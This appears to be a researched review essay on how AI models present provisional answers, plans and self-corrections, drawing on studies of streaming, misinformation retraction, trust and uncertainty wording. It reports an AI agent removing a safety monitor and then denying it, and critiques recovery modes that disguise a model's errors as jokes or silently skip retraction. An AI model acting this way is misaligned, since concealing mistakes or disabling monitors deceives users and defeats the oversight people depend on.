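An assistant can show a plan early without claiming anything that may turn out to be false. If it writes "I'll check the database logs and then the network" and finds the database healthy, it has nothing to retract. But some plans contain hidden claims. For example, "Restart the database to clear the fault" implies that the database is at fault.

In *PLANTAIN*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to think briefly, show a step-by-step plan, think again and then answer. They first fine-tuned the models on 125 examples. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correctly formatted responses for plans that another language model judged helpful and for code that passed its tests. They tested the models on mathematics, programming, database queries and reading comprehension.

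| Method | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters | Thinking tokens before first output (4 billion / 8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, then answer | 56.9% | 59.0% | 1,419 / 1,538 |
| Plan first | 58.8% | 61.6% | 516 / 520 |
| Plan first, with a judge who can reject plans | 61.8% | 64.8% | 546 / 571 |

The wait for the first output fell by about two-thirds. But this output is a plan, so the user still has to wait for the answer. The figures in the last row also include only the tokens before the first plan, even if the judge later rejected it.

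The judge, another language model playing the user, saw the request and the plan but not the assistant's reasoning. After each rejection, the assistant could see the rejected plans and wrote a different one. The judge rejected 22% of first plans and approved about 62% of the first replacements.

Liang and colleagues also had the judge evaluate complete answers from the think-then-answer model, which started over after a rejection. For the larger model, accuracy was 63.6%, slightly below the 64.8% from judging plans, and the first output came after 3,348 tokens. An early objection was therefore at least as useful as a late one and required much less computation.

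The gains in accuracy depend partly on a limit of 4,096 tokens. Models that thought first often failed to finish within it, so the researchers had to cut them off and ask for an answer. With twice as many tokens, the advantage of showing a plan shrank to about one percentage point, or two with the judge. The chance to object early is therefore a stronger reason to show a plan than accuracy is.

No human users took part in these tests. A real engineer might know something the judge could not, such as that the database moved to another machine yesterday. She might also approve a bad plan because it looks orderly.

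### First words that cannot be taken back

Watches and smart glasses have too little power to run even a small conventional language model continuously, and a reply from a distant data centre can take several seconds. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a tiny model of 8 to 30 million parameters, which runs on the device and writes the first four to eight words of the answer. A large model in the cloud completes it.

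On a small single-board computer, a model with 28 million parameters produced its first four words in 55 milliseconds. People read about four words per second, so an opening of four to eight words gives them one or two seconds of reading while a larger model prepares the rest. But the device displays these words immediately, and the larger model can't delete them. It has to continue mid-sentence as if it had written the opening itself.

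The large model corrected 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings. This is about one correction for every hundred words the tiny model wrote. These rates leave out any errors the large model did not correct.

Short openings are safer partly because they contain so few claims. When a user asked how many people live in Seattle, the eight-word opening was "As of 2021, the estimated population of Seattle", which contained nothing false for the large model to correct. The sixteen-word opening continued by giving the population as 37 million, which the large model had to correct to 749,000.

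A bad opening can also start a reply that the assistant should not give. Cheng and colleagues tested 80 requests that it should not answer directly, such as how to break into an email account. The tiny model refused 31. The large model turned 33 of the other 49 into harmless replies but failed with the remaining 16. The researchers didn't report how the large model would handle these requests alone, so it's unclear how much the openings contributed to the failures.

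The researchers designed three ways for the large model to recover from a bad opening. In explicit correction, it starts a new line with "Correction:" and gives the right information in one sentence. In natural recovery, it writes a bridging sentence of at most twelve words and is instructed not to explain the mistake or use words such as "wrong" and "incorrect". In humorous recovery, it presents the mistake as a deliberate detour and returns to the facts with a joke.

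For example, a user asked about TFLite Micro, which is software for running machine-learning models on very small devices. The tiny model began, "TFLite Micro is a company that specializes in".

| Recovery mode | How the large model continued |
|---|---|
| Explicit | It wrote "Correction:" and explained that TFLite Micro is not a company but a lightweight version of a program called TensorFlow Lite. |
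| Natural | It wrote "Wait, that's not right" and explained that TFLite Micro is a machine-learning framework, not a company. |
| Humorous | It finished the false sentence with a claim about sensors for spacecraft, wrote "just kidding" and then gave the correct description. |

Cheng and colleagues asked each of 15 unpaid volunteers, aged 26 to 51, to compare ten pairs of answers, one written by both models together and one by the large model alone. The volunteers preferred the joint answer in 28.0% of cases and the large model's in 22.7%, and saw no difference in 49.3%. Each volunteer then ranked the three recovery modes for ten questions in which the opening had needed correction. Natural recovery was the most popular, humour also did well, and explicit correction came last.

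### Popular repairs and honest repairs

The volunteers may simply have disliked the word "Correction:" in the middle of a casual reply, so this result doesn't show that people want assistants to hide their mistakes. The explicit version differed from the natural one in its label and formal tone as well as its openness. In the TFLite example, the natural version was just as clear about the mistake, despite its instructions.

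The study also measured only preference, not whether the volunteers noticed the error or remembered the right answer. The ratings for sign-language captions show that people don't always prefer the system that informs them best.

Humorous recovery is the hardest of the three to defend. In the TFLite example, the large model added a second falsehood to the tiny model's and then presented both as a joke. This gave a false account of the first error, which was a genuine mistake. The reply never acknowledged that mistake, so it didn't retract it either. A user who saw many such replies would underestimate how often the assistant is wrong.

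Natural recovery can be honest if the bridging sentence makes clear that the earlier claim was false. But if the large model follows its instructions strictly, it may change the subject without withdrawing the claim. This may be harmless when the opening was an obviously irrelevant fragment, but it would be dangerous if the opening named the wrong server to restart. Cheng and colleagues themselves recommend explicit correction when the stakes are high.

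A reply can usually be both smooth and honest. For example, "Actually, it isn't a company. It's software for very small devices" sounds natural and tells the reader which claim to discard. Designers should try improving the tone of a correction in this way before they consider making the correction less visible.

### Hiding revisions or showing them

Hiding an answer until it is stable makes the most sense when the user can't help improve it. Someone reading live translated captions of speech she doesn't understand gains little from seeing each early version, and she may pass on a sentence that is about to change. Hiding also has little downside when a short delay removes most of the revisions, and it can prevent mistakes such as an engineer restarting a database because of a diagnosis that is later retracted.

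But hiding an answer can waste time. In mathematics, reasoning models mostly confirm their first answer, so a user who waits for the rechecking often gets the same answer later. A captioning system withholds text for only a few seconds, but an assistant may work for an hour. If it starts from a false premise, a user who sees its provisional answer early could correct it in the first minute.

The choice should therefore depend on what the user can contribute and what she might do with a wrong answer. An engineer who knows the system well should see the assistant's plan at once, because she can correct it and has to take very little on trust. The assistant can also show her observations as they come in. "Hundreds of database queries have timed out" remains true even if the assistant later suspects the network instead of the database, so it doesn't have to withdraw that statement.

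The assistant should usually hold back the diagnosis itself until it has checked the main alternative, especially if a wrong one would lead to a restart. If the engineer has to act before then, it should give her its interim diagnosis and say that it hasn't checked the network yet. Once she has seen a diagnosis, the assistant should tell her if it changes. Silently replacing "database" with "network" would keep the screen tidier, but she might not look again before restarting the database.

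## How users read provisional and retracted answers

An engineer who has read that the database diagnosis was wrong may still rely on it. Psychologists call this tendency of retracted information to keep shaping people's reasoning the continued influence effect. They have studied it mostly with news stories in which a later message retracts an earlier one, so their results may not apply fully to an assistant that corrects itself mid-reply.

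### The warehouse fire

The psychologists Johnson and Seifert published the best-known experiment in 1994. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders contributed to the fire. Some participants later read a message saying that the warehouse held no paint or gas. Participants then answer questions such as "what could have caused the explosions?", and the researchers count the answers that rely on the paint or gas.

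Even after the retraction, these participants mention the paint or gas more often than people who never read about them. A retraction typically cuts such answers by half at most. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people keep giving such answers even when they remember the retraction well.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated part of the experiment online with 78 people. The false lead came in the sixth of 15 messages. Two groups read a retraction in the thirteenth, and one of them also read in the next message that the cause was arson. Both groups mentioned the paint or gas less often than a group that read no retraction. But everyone had read the false lead, so the experiment couldn't measure how much it still influenced people after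 the retraction. The groups were also too small to show whether the arson explanation helped.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find that retracted information keeps some influence on average, but their estimates of its size differ. Chan and colleagues estimated a large remaining effect in 2017, while Walter and Tukachinsky estimated a very small one in 2020. A designer can therefore expect a retraction to help, but can't assume that any particular share of the error will persist.

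The type of claim also affects whether people keep relying on it after a retraction. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave participants the same discredited information either as a possible cause of the event or as an incidental detail. Participants kept using it only when it supplied a cause. A diagnosis such as "the database is at fault" is a causal claim, so it is the kind of statement users are most likely to keep relying on after the assistant retracts it.

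### Two explanations

One explanation is that people fail to update their mental model, the account of events that they build as they read. The paint and gas explain the explosions, and removing them leaves a gap. Readers may prefer a complete but false account to a true but incomplete one. Similarly, if the assistant retracts its database diagnosis by saying only that the database is healthy, the engineer no longer has an explanation for why the queries timed out.

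The other explanation is that people store both the claim and the retraction but fail to retrieve the retraction. The original claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering that it was withdrawn takes effort. Other experiments support this explanation, since the effect was stronger when the claim was more familiar or when people recalled the retraction less well.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. They gave 435 people a report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One speaker blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each speaker was either a reliable journalist or a blogger with a record of misleading claims.

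Some participants learned how credible each speaker was before reading the statement. The rest learned this only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about the situation. After 45 minutes of other tasks, everyone rated claims, including one that the company should take responsibility.

By then all the participants knew about the speakers' credibility. If the effect came only from retrieval, credibility should have influenced both groups' ratings. It influenced only the people who had known about it from the start, which suggests that credibility matters while people are building their mental model. In that group, participants' understanding just after the retraction accounted for all of the first speaker's influence and part of the second's. Hey and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the updating explanation, but they also report effects that it can't explain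 alone. The two explanations are compatible, and both may be partly right.

Warning people in advance helps only partly. *Explicit warnings* reports that giving people a detailed description of the continued influence effect at the outset reduced their reliance on the retracted information but did not eliminate it. A standing notice that an assistant's answers may change is much less specific, so it is unlikely to solve the problem.

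### Retracted claims about people

A retraction may also have to correct what the engineer's colleagues think of the database team.

The evidence on impressions of people is mixed. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral. One damaging statement said that he had an affair with his best friend's wife in the first experiment, kicked his dog in the head in the second, and cut down his neighbours' tree in the third. Some participants later read that he had not done it, and everyone then rated how likeable he was.

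After the retraction, people who had read about the affair or the tree liked John about as much as people who had read only neutral statements, but those who had read about the dog still liked him slightly less. Across the pooled experiments, the estimated lasting effect on likability was −0.13 in standardised units (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.09), which is compatible with no lasting effect or a modest one.

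Other experiments did find lasting effects, for example when the retracted claim was a psychiatric diagnosis or an allegation against a politician from a party the reader opposed. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that retractions may work less well when the claim fits what people already believe. If so, a false accusation against the database team would do more lasting harm among colleagues who already thought the team was careless.

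### Corrections that come seconds later

In the online version of the warehouse experiment, each message stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, so the retraction came more than a minute after the false lead. In the waterworks experiment, participants answered nine questions about the situation before they read the retraction. An assistant, by contrast, may withdraw its diagnosis in the next sentence, before the engineer has drawn any conclusions from it.

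Both explanations suggest that such a quick correction should work better, because the engineer has built less on the claim and reads the claim and the retraction together. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis also found that corrections worked better when they came from the original source and worse after a delay, so an assistant that corrects itself at once has both advantages.

These advantages shrink if the correction comes four paragraphs later, and they largely disappear if the engineer has already restarted the database and explained the outage to her colleagues. The second case resembles the classic experiments, because she has used the diagnosis to make sense of other events.

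None of the experiments described here directly tested an immediate correction. To do so, researchers could show participants a streamed reply that names the cause of a problem and withdraws it one sentence, one paragraph or ten minutes later, then ask them about the problem the next day. They would also need a control group that never saw the false diagnosis. Until then, it is reasonable to expect a false diagnosis to have less lasting influence if it is corrected immediately, but not to assume that it has none.

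### Who should correct the error

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested whether it matters which system corrects a chatbot's false statement. They recruited 120 people to talk to a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew falsely said either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, the correction came from either Drew itself, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a webpage.

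The table shows how far participants' belief in the false statement fell and how they rated Drew afterwards. All ratings used a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief were small and not statistically significant. But Drew was rated about 0.8 points higher when Drew made the correction than when another source did.

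Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but their design can't show this. Participants didn't rate Drew before the error, and no group talked to an error-free Drew, so self-correction may have reduced the damage without preventing it. Each group had only 40 people, and the reported statistics imply that the main comparisons included about 102 of the 120. A study this small could easily miss a modest difference in belief. It also tested only two health myths, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about chatbot errors in general.

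Higher trust isn't necessarily justified. One participant took the correction as a sign that Drew "learns and updates his sources", although the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. Sen and Lee also cite an earlier study by Bluvstein and colleagues, in which people thought AI agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that made none. If that result holds generally, users may give an assistant too much credit for fixing mistakes that a better assistant would have avoided.

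In the same study, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more, but only when Drew made the correction. The correlation was 0.38 in that group and close to zero in the others. Self-disclosure was one of several relationship measures examined, so the result needs replication. It is a weak reason to add small talk to an assistant, especially since some participants in the other groups came to see Drew's friendliness as manipulation after they learned of the error.

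The outage assistant should normally withdraw its own diagnosis instead of leaving a separate tool to contradict it, because this seems to work about as well and preserves more trust. Whether the engineer should trust the assistant that much depends on how often it is right.

### Trust in assistants that are always wrong

People can be slow to notice that an assistant is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (November 2026) reported four experiments on this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, which in most of the experiments was a language model told to argue for an assigned answer.

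In the first four conversations, the helpful version always argued for the right answer and the unhelpful version for the wrong one. In the fifth, both versions argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers recorded how often participants switched to the assistant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others received no feedback.

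The first two experiments ended with a question on which the participant had little confidence. The third ended with the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong in the last conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after a helpful record | Switched after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low confidence | Yes | 95% | 61% |
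| 2: low confidence | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: high confidence | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: high confidence | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, even where the figures were 38% and 48%. The third experiment is the most convincing because it randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two ran at different times.

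Participants without feedback were still somewhat sensitive to errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but only 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted false claims did not become more sceptical of the assistant later. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

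Even people who recognised that the assistant was unreliable sometimes accepted its answers. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still switched to its answer in the final conversation.

The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisors, and every participant received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The gap appeared in the first conversation, before either advisor had a record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors, rather than building trust gradually.

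These results give assistants a reason to retract errors openly. An engineer who never learns that a diagnosis was wrong can't take the error into account next time. But the feedback in these experiments came from the researchers, and participants had no reason to doubt it. Nobody tested whether an assistant's own admissions would reduce reliance in the same way. The experiment with Drew suggests they might not, since people may take an admission as a sign of honesty and competence.

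The assistants had instructions to defend their assigned answer, but they retracted it in 4% of conversations, almost always when it was false. Among participants who had initially disagreed with the assistant, 8% ended up with its assigned answer if it backed down, compared with 71% if it didn't. This comparison isn't a fair test of whether retractions work within a conversation, because the assistants were more likely to back down when people disagreed with them. These participants had also started with the opposite answer, and many may simply have kept it.

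The experiments covered short conversations in a single session, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. An engineer whose shop is offline has more reason to check an answer than they did. If a restart doesn't bring the shop back, she also has reason to doubt the diagnosis. People who ask about history or diet may never get such feedback.

### What readers notice in a reasoning trace

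Showing users the assistant's reasoning might help them find errors without outside feedback. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people. Each participant saw a picture and a description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning attributed to an AI model, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some chains were sound, and the researchers had added one kind of error to the others.

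| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers failed to notice about 60% of the missing steps. This is the most worrying result for provisional answers, because an answer is often provisional when the assistant hasn't done some check. If the assistant writes "the queries timed out, so the database is at fault", an engineer reading this has to notice that the assistant never looked at the network. Missing steps were also the most common error the researchers found in reasoning from six real models.

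Readers' trust averaged 3.12 when they missed an added error, almost the same as for sound reasoning, and 1.99 when they noticed one. Trust was also strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and people who agreed more were somewhat less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues point out that people could be rejecting a verdict because they have found a flaw in the reasoning, so this doesn't show that agreement makes people careless.

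Confident wording also reduced the share of readers who reported an error, from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5%, while leaving trust almost unchanged.

Readers in this study could not look up whether a moral verdict was correct, so people may do better with technical problems. But the researchers asked all participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which should have made participants more alert than ordinary users.

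An unexplained switch from the database to the network looks like a contradiction, so the result for contradictions is also relevant to silent revision. If readers of diagnoses behave like Park and colleagues' participants, many will notice the contradiction and lose trust, and roughly a third will miss it. The study didn't test whether an explicit retraction would prevent either problem.

### Reactions to repeated self-checks

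Real reasoning traces are much longer than those chains and contain many rechecks. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied how 18 people read three traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Rechecking and refinement made up 65% of the steps in one trace and 88% in another. Participants read one trace as plain text and explored the others through two interactive displays that grouped the steps into phases and summarised them.

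Some participants said that the model's repeated self-checks and hesitations made them doubt the answer. Most of the others said these made them trust it more, because they understood how the model had reached its result. Felder and colleagues don't report how many people reacted each way. Some of the reassurance also came from the displays rather than the checks.

Most rechecks repeat the earlier answer, so a reader who sees ten of them can't reliably infer that the model is struggling or that it has verified the answer ten times. The reader can better judge whether the answer is right by knowing whether a check used a different method or new evidence.

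Participants also had trouble finding the step at which the model became confident in an answer. With the plain text, 11 of 18 identified it, compared with 13 using one display and 8 using the other, so the displays didn't clearly help. The displays did make it much easier to judge how much of the trace was rechecking. The typical error in these estimates fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, mainly because the displays showed the answer directly.

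The problems were easy, and nearly everyone judged correctly whether the model's final answer was right, so the study can't show whether rechecks help people catch wrong answers. It does suggest that a user who opens a long trace may not be able to tell which conclusions still stood at the end, so the final answer should state those plainly.

### Forecasts that change

Weather forecasters believe that consistent forecasts are important for public trust, and they can be reluctant to change a published forecast even when newer information might make it more accurate.

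In *The Impact of Inconsistent Forecasts on Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2018) tested whether this reluctance makes sense. Participants had to decide whether to close schools because of snow. They saw one forecast two days ahead and another the day before, made their decision, learned how much snow had fallen, and rated their trust in the forecasts. If the forecast rose from two inches on Monday to four on Tuesday, and six inches fell on Wednesday, it was both inconsistent and inaccurate. The researchers varied inconsistency and inaccuracy separately. The first experiment had 363 participants, and inconsistent forecasts differed by 1.5 inches on average.

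*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020) reports that inconsistency reduced trust, but in most cases inaccuracy reduced it more. A forecaster who keeps an outdated prediction to look consistent therefore risks losing more trust than they would by changing it.

The same reasoning supports an assistant that changes its diagnosis when the evidence changes. But people expect snow forecasts to change by an inch or two, while a switch from blaming the database to blaming the network replaces one explanation with another, so it may reduce trust more than a revised forecast does.

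A more important difference is that participants always found out how much snow had fallen. Users of an assistant often don't learn the right answer, so they may notice every retraction but few uncorrected errors. In those cases, an assistant could lose less trust by sticking to a wrong answer than by retracting it. A developer who optimised an assistant only for users' trust might therefore teach it to avoid retractions that users need.

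## Wording a tentative claim

An assistant's wording of a claim affects how much trust it loses if it later retracts the claim. It could tell an engineer "It's the database" or "It's probably the database, but I haven't checked the network" based on the same logs, but only the second answer prepares the engineer for a change in the diagnosis. A marker is any word, number or label that shows how provisional a claim is.

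### Four things a marker can convey

With a marker, the assistant can tell the engineer how likely the diagnosis is to be right, how much of the work it has finished, what evidence is missing, or what finding would make it withdraw the diagnosis.

"70% likely" and "not yet checked" convey different information, and a reader may need both to decide whether to act now or wait. Suppose two assistants each give a 70% chance that the database caused a fault. The first has run every test it can. The second has yet to run a one-minute network test, which will leave it 90% sure of one cause, either the database or the network. If acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes ten minutes, an engineer who acts at once loses three minutes on average with either assistant. If she waits for the second assistant's test, she loses only two on average, one for the test and one from the remaining 10% chance of error.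 She should therefore wait for the second assistant but not for the first, which has no more tests to run.

An unchecked claim can be very likely. If the last fifty outages with a certain error message all came from the database, the assistant can be confident about the cause of a new one before it opens a log. A diagnosis may also stay doubtful after every check, for example when two faults leave the same traces.

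Naming the missing evidence is more useful than calling a diagnosis "preliminary", because the engineer may have that evidence herself. She might know, for example, that a colleague replaced a network switch this morning. The assistant also shouldn't rely on her to notice what is missing, since readers in Park and colleagues' experiment overlooked about 60% of missing steps.

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) separates direct uncertainty, such as a 25% chance of rain, from indirect uncertainty, which is about how good the basis for the forecast is. A forecast for tomorrow and one for a day two years away might both give a 25% chance of rain, but tomorrow's has a much better basis.

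In two experiments, researchers asked people to decide on emergency aid for alpaca farmers in Peru, whose animals can die on very cold nights. Participants saw a chart of the possible overnight temperatures, and some also learned how confident the forecaster was. They decided more cautiously when the forecaster was less confident, and also when the chart showed a wider spread of temperatures, so people can use both kinds of information at once. The experiments don't show that the confidence ratings improved decisions, because "low confidence" has no defined value and there is no single correct way to combine it with a probability.

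### Hedges, numbers, labels and conditions

| Marker | Example | What the engineer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "It's probably the database." | Roughly how likely the diagnosis is | People understand the word differently |
| Probability | "There's a 70% chance it's the database." | How likely the diagnosis is | It can look more exact than the evidence allows |
| Status label | "Preliminary: network not checked" | How far the work has got | It gives no likelihood |
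| Withdrawal condition | "If packets are going missing, I'll withdraw this." | What could change the diagnosis | The assistant may not look for it |

People can interpret the same verbal hedge very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Padilla and colleagues report that a long line of research has found that the probabilities people attach to such phrases vary widely with the person and the context.

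Some organisations give their hedges fixed meanings. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. But this only helps readers who know the scale, so an assistant that has a numerical probability should put it next to the hedge.

Numbers remove the ambiguity but can be hard to reason with. Padilla and colleagues describe a study in which gynaecologists were told that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it. Only 21% correctly worked out the chance that a patient who tested positive had cancer. After training to turn probabilities into frequencies, 87% got it right. In frequencies, 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 without it, so only about 9 in 98 positive results indicate cancer.

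An assistant can also give a frequency, such as "The database was at fault in seven of the last ten outages with logs like these." The engineer then knows that the 70% comes from only ten cases. If the assistant has no such record, a bare "70%" may sound more precise to her than it is.

Status labels describe work, so someone can compare them with a record of what the assistant did. "Checked against the network logs" is better than "checked", which may mean only that the assistant reread its own reasoning. A program around the model can add the label once the test has run, which is safer than relying on the model's own account. In October 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

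A withdrawal condition gives the engineer something to test if it names a finding that could realistically turn up and would count against the diagnosis. "I'll reconsider if new evidence emerges" fits any claim, so it doesn't help her test this one. A very narrow condition can mislead her into thinking that nothing else would change the diagnosis.

### When a certain claim turns out wrong

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) report a randomised trial of whether admitting uncertainty protects trust when conflicting information arrives later. They asked 328 adults in the UK to imagine hearing a government representative announce a COVID-19 vaccine. This was in November 2020, before most people had heard how well the real vaccines worked.

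The study used two versions of a vaccine announcement, one worded with certainty and one with uncertainty. In the certain version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and said that it would significantly reduce infections and allow the government to lift restrictions. In the uncertain version, the representative said that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective and explained that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. The vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections, and the restrictions "may" end. All participants then imagined reading, a week later, that the vaccine was closer to 40% effective, according to the most reliable research.

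Right after the announcement, the two groups were almost equal in their trust in the representative and their willingness to get the vaccine, differing by 0.01 standard deviations on both measures. After the conflicting research, trust fell in both groups, but it fell 0.34 standard deviations further (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56) among people who had heard the certain version, which is a fairly small effect. Willingness to get the vaccine also fell further in that group, by the same amount. However, the final gap in willingness was only 0.20 standard deviations and could be due to chance, so the evidence for lasting harm is stronger for trust.

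The uncertain announcement was also wrong, because 40% lies outside its range, but it still preserved more trust. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people who hear about uncertainty expect the information to change, and that unjustified certainty may look like an attempt to mislead. Their trial can't separate the effects of the range, the explanation and the cautious wording, because the uncertain version had all three.

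The scenario was hypothetical, and participants imagined a week passing instead of waiting one. The new figure also came from other researchers, whereas an assistant often has to correct itself. Sen and Lee found that people rated a chatbot as more trustworthy when it made its own correction, so the wording of the original claim might matter less when an assistant corrects itself.

Admitting uncertainty can reduce trust. Batteux and colleagues cite an earlier study of an imaginary pandemic in which vaguer statements, such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be", reduced trust and willingness to get a vaccine from the start. Giving a range and a reason, as the representative did in the newer trial, may help, but that trial compared the uncertain announcement only with a certain one, not with a vaguer one.

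### One sentence about certainty

Confident wording can also affect people before anything has gone wrong. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people, who each read six answers to factual questions, all with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with a sentence expressing hesitation, and some with neither. Participants then accepted or rejected each answer.

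| Last sentence of the reasoning | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| None | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Hesitant | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

The researchers also put an error into half of the reasoning. One flawed version placed Miami in California but on the Atlantic, and correctly concluded that it isn't on the West Coast. Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The gap between certain and hesitant wording was larger, at 12 percentage points, although the wording was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound.

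So people responded to a marker that was unrelated to reliability. The answer in the Miami example was correct, and anyone who rejected it because of the hesitant sentence made a mistake. Sun and colleagues conclude that expressions of certainty need to match how reliable the system is. Park and colleagues' finding that readers report fewer errors when the wording is confident is consistent with that conclusion.

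A fall in trust isn't always bad. If the assistant hasn't checked the network, the engineer should rely less on its diagnosis. Some participants in Sun and colleagues' study commented that statements of uncertainty helped them decide how much to trust an answer, and some valued seeing the AI correct itself.

### Highlighting, hiding or blurring doubtful details

An assistant could also leave out the parts of an answer that it doubts. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared this with several ways of showing the doubtful parts. Do and Geyer recruited 148 fellow IBM employees to read short biographies written by ChatGPT. Human annotators had already marked each fact as correct or incorrect, and on average 43% were incorrect.

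Each participant read four biographies in one of five designs. After each one, they judged whether a statement about the person was true, and could look it up on Wikipedia. The table shows their trust in the system and how often they judged correctly.

| Design | Example | Trust (1–5) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" | 3.22 | 78% |
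| Incorrect facts highlighted | The same sentence, with the doubtful part in orange | 3.23 | 66% |
| Correct facts highlighted | The same sentence, with the reliable part in blue | 3.31 | 78% |
| Incorrect facts removed | "He studied architecture [..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Incorrect facts blurred | "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s" | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing or blurring the incorrect facts led to more trust than any other design, and to better judgements than highlighting them. Highlighting them did no better than plain text. Do and Geyer also mention an earlier study in which people wondered why an AI highlighted its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

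These results make hiding look better than it would be in practice. The annotators knew which facts were wrong, so removing or blurring them made the biographies more accurate, and people had good reason to trust those versions more. An assistant can only estimate whether its claims are right. If its diagnoses each have a 70% chance of being right, hiding them will withhold correct diagnoses more often than wrong ones.

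Blurring works well when the assistant can support a less specific claim, such as "The shop isn't getting replies from the database". But the engineer can't tell from that claim what to restart, so the assistant should add that it suspects the database and hasn't confirmed it, so that she can ask for more. Even the design that removed facts marked each gap with "[..]", because people in earlier interviews wanted to know that something was missing.

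### Developers' written norms

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version, which has five core values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

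Earlier versions dealt with hedging more directly. The first, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages hedging for its own sake, since it places a hedged right answer below a confident one. The October 2025 version listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes, such as giving the wrong dose of medication.

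*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, shows that "Express uncertainty" was a separate principle in the early 2025 version of the spec, but only as a guideline. Guidelines in the current version are still weak defaults that context can override, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The same review describes a new section that requires models to support human oversight and correction. That section concerns people's ability to correct the model, rather than the model withdrawing its own mistaken claims.

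Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A character-based approach leaves more to the model's judgement, including when to mark a claim as tentative.

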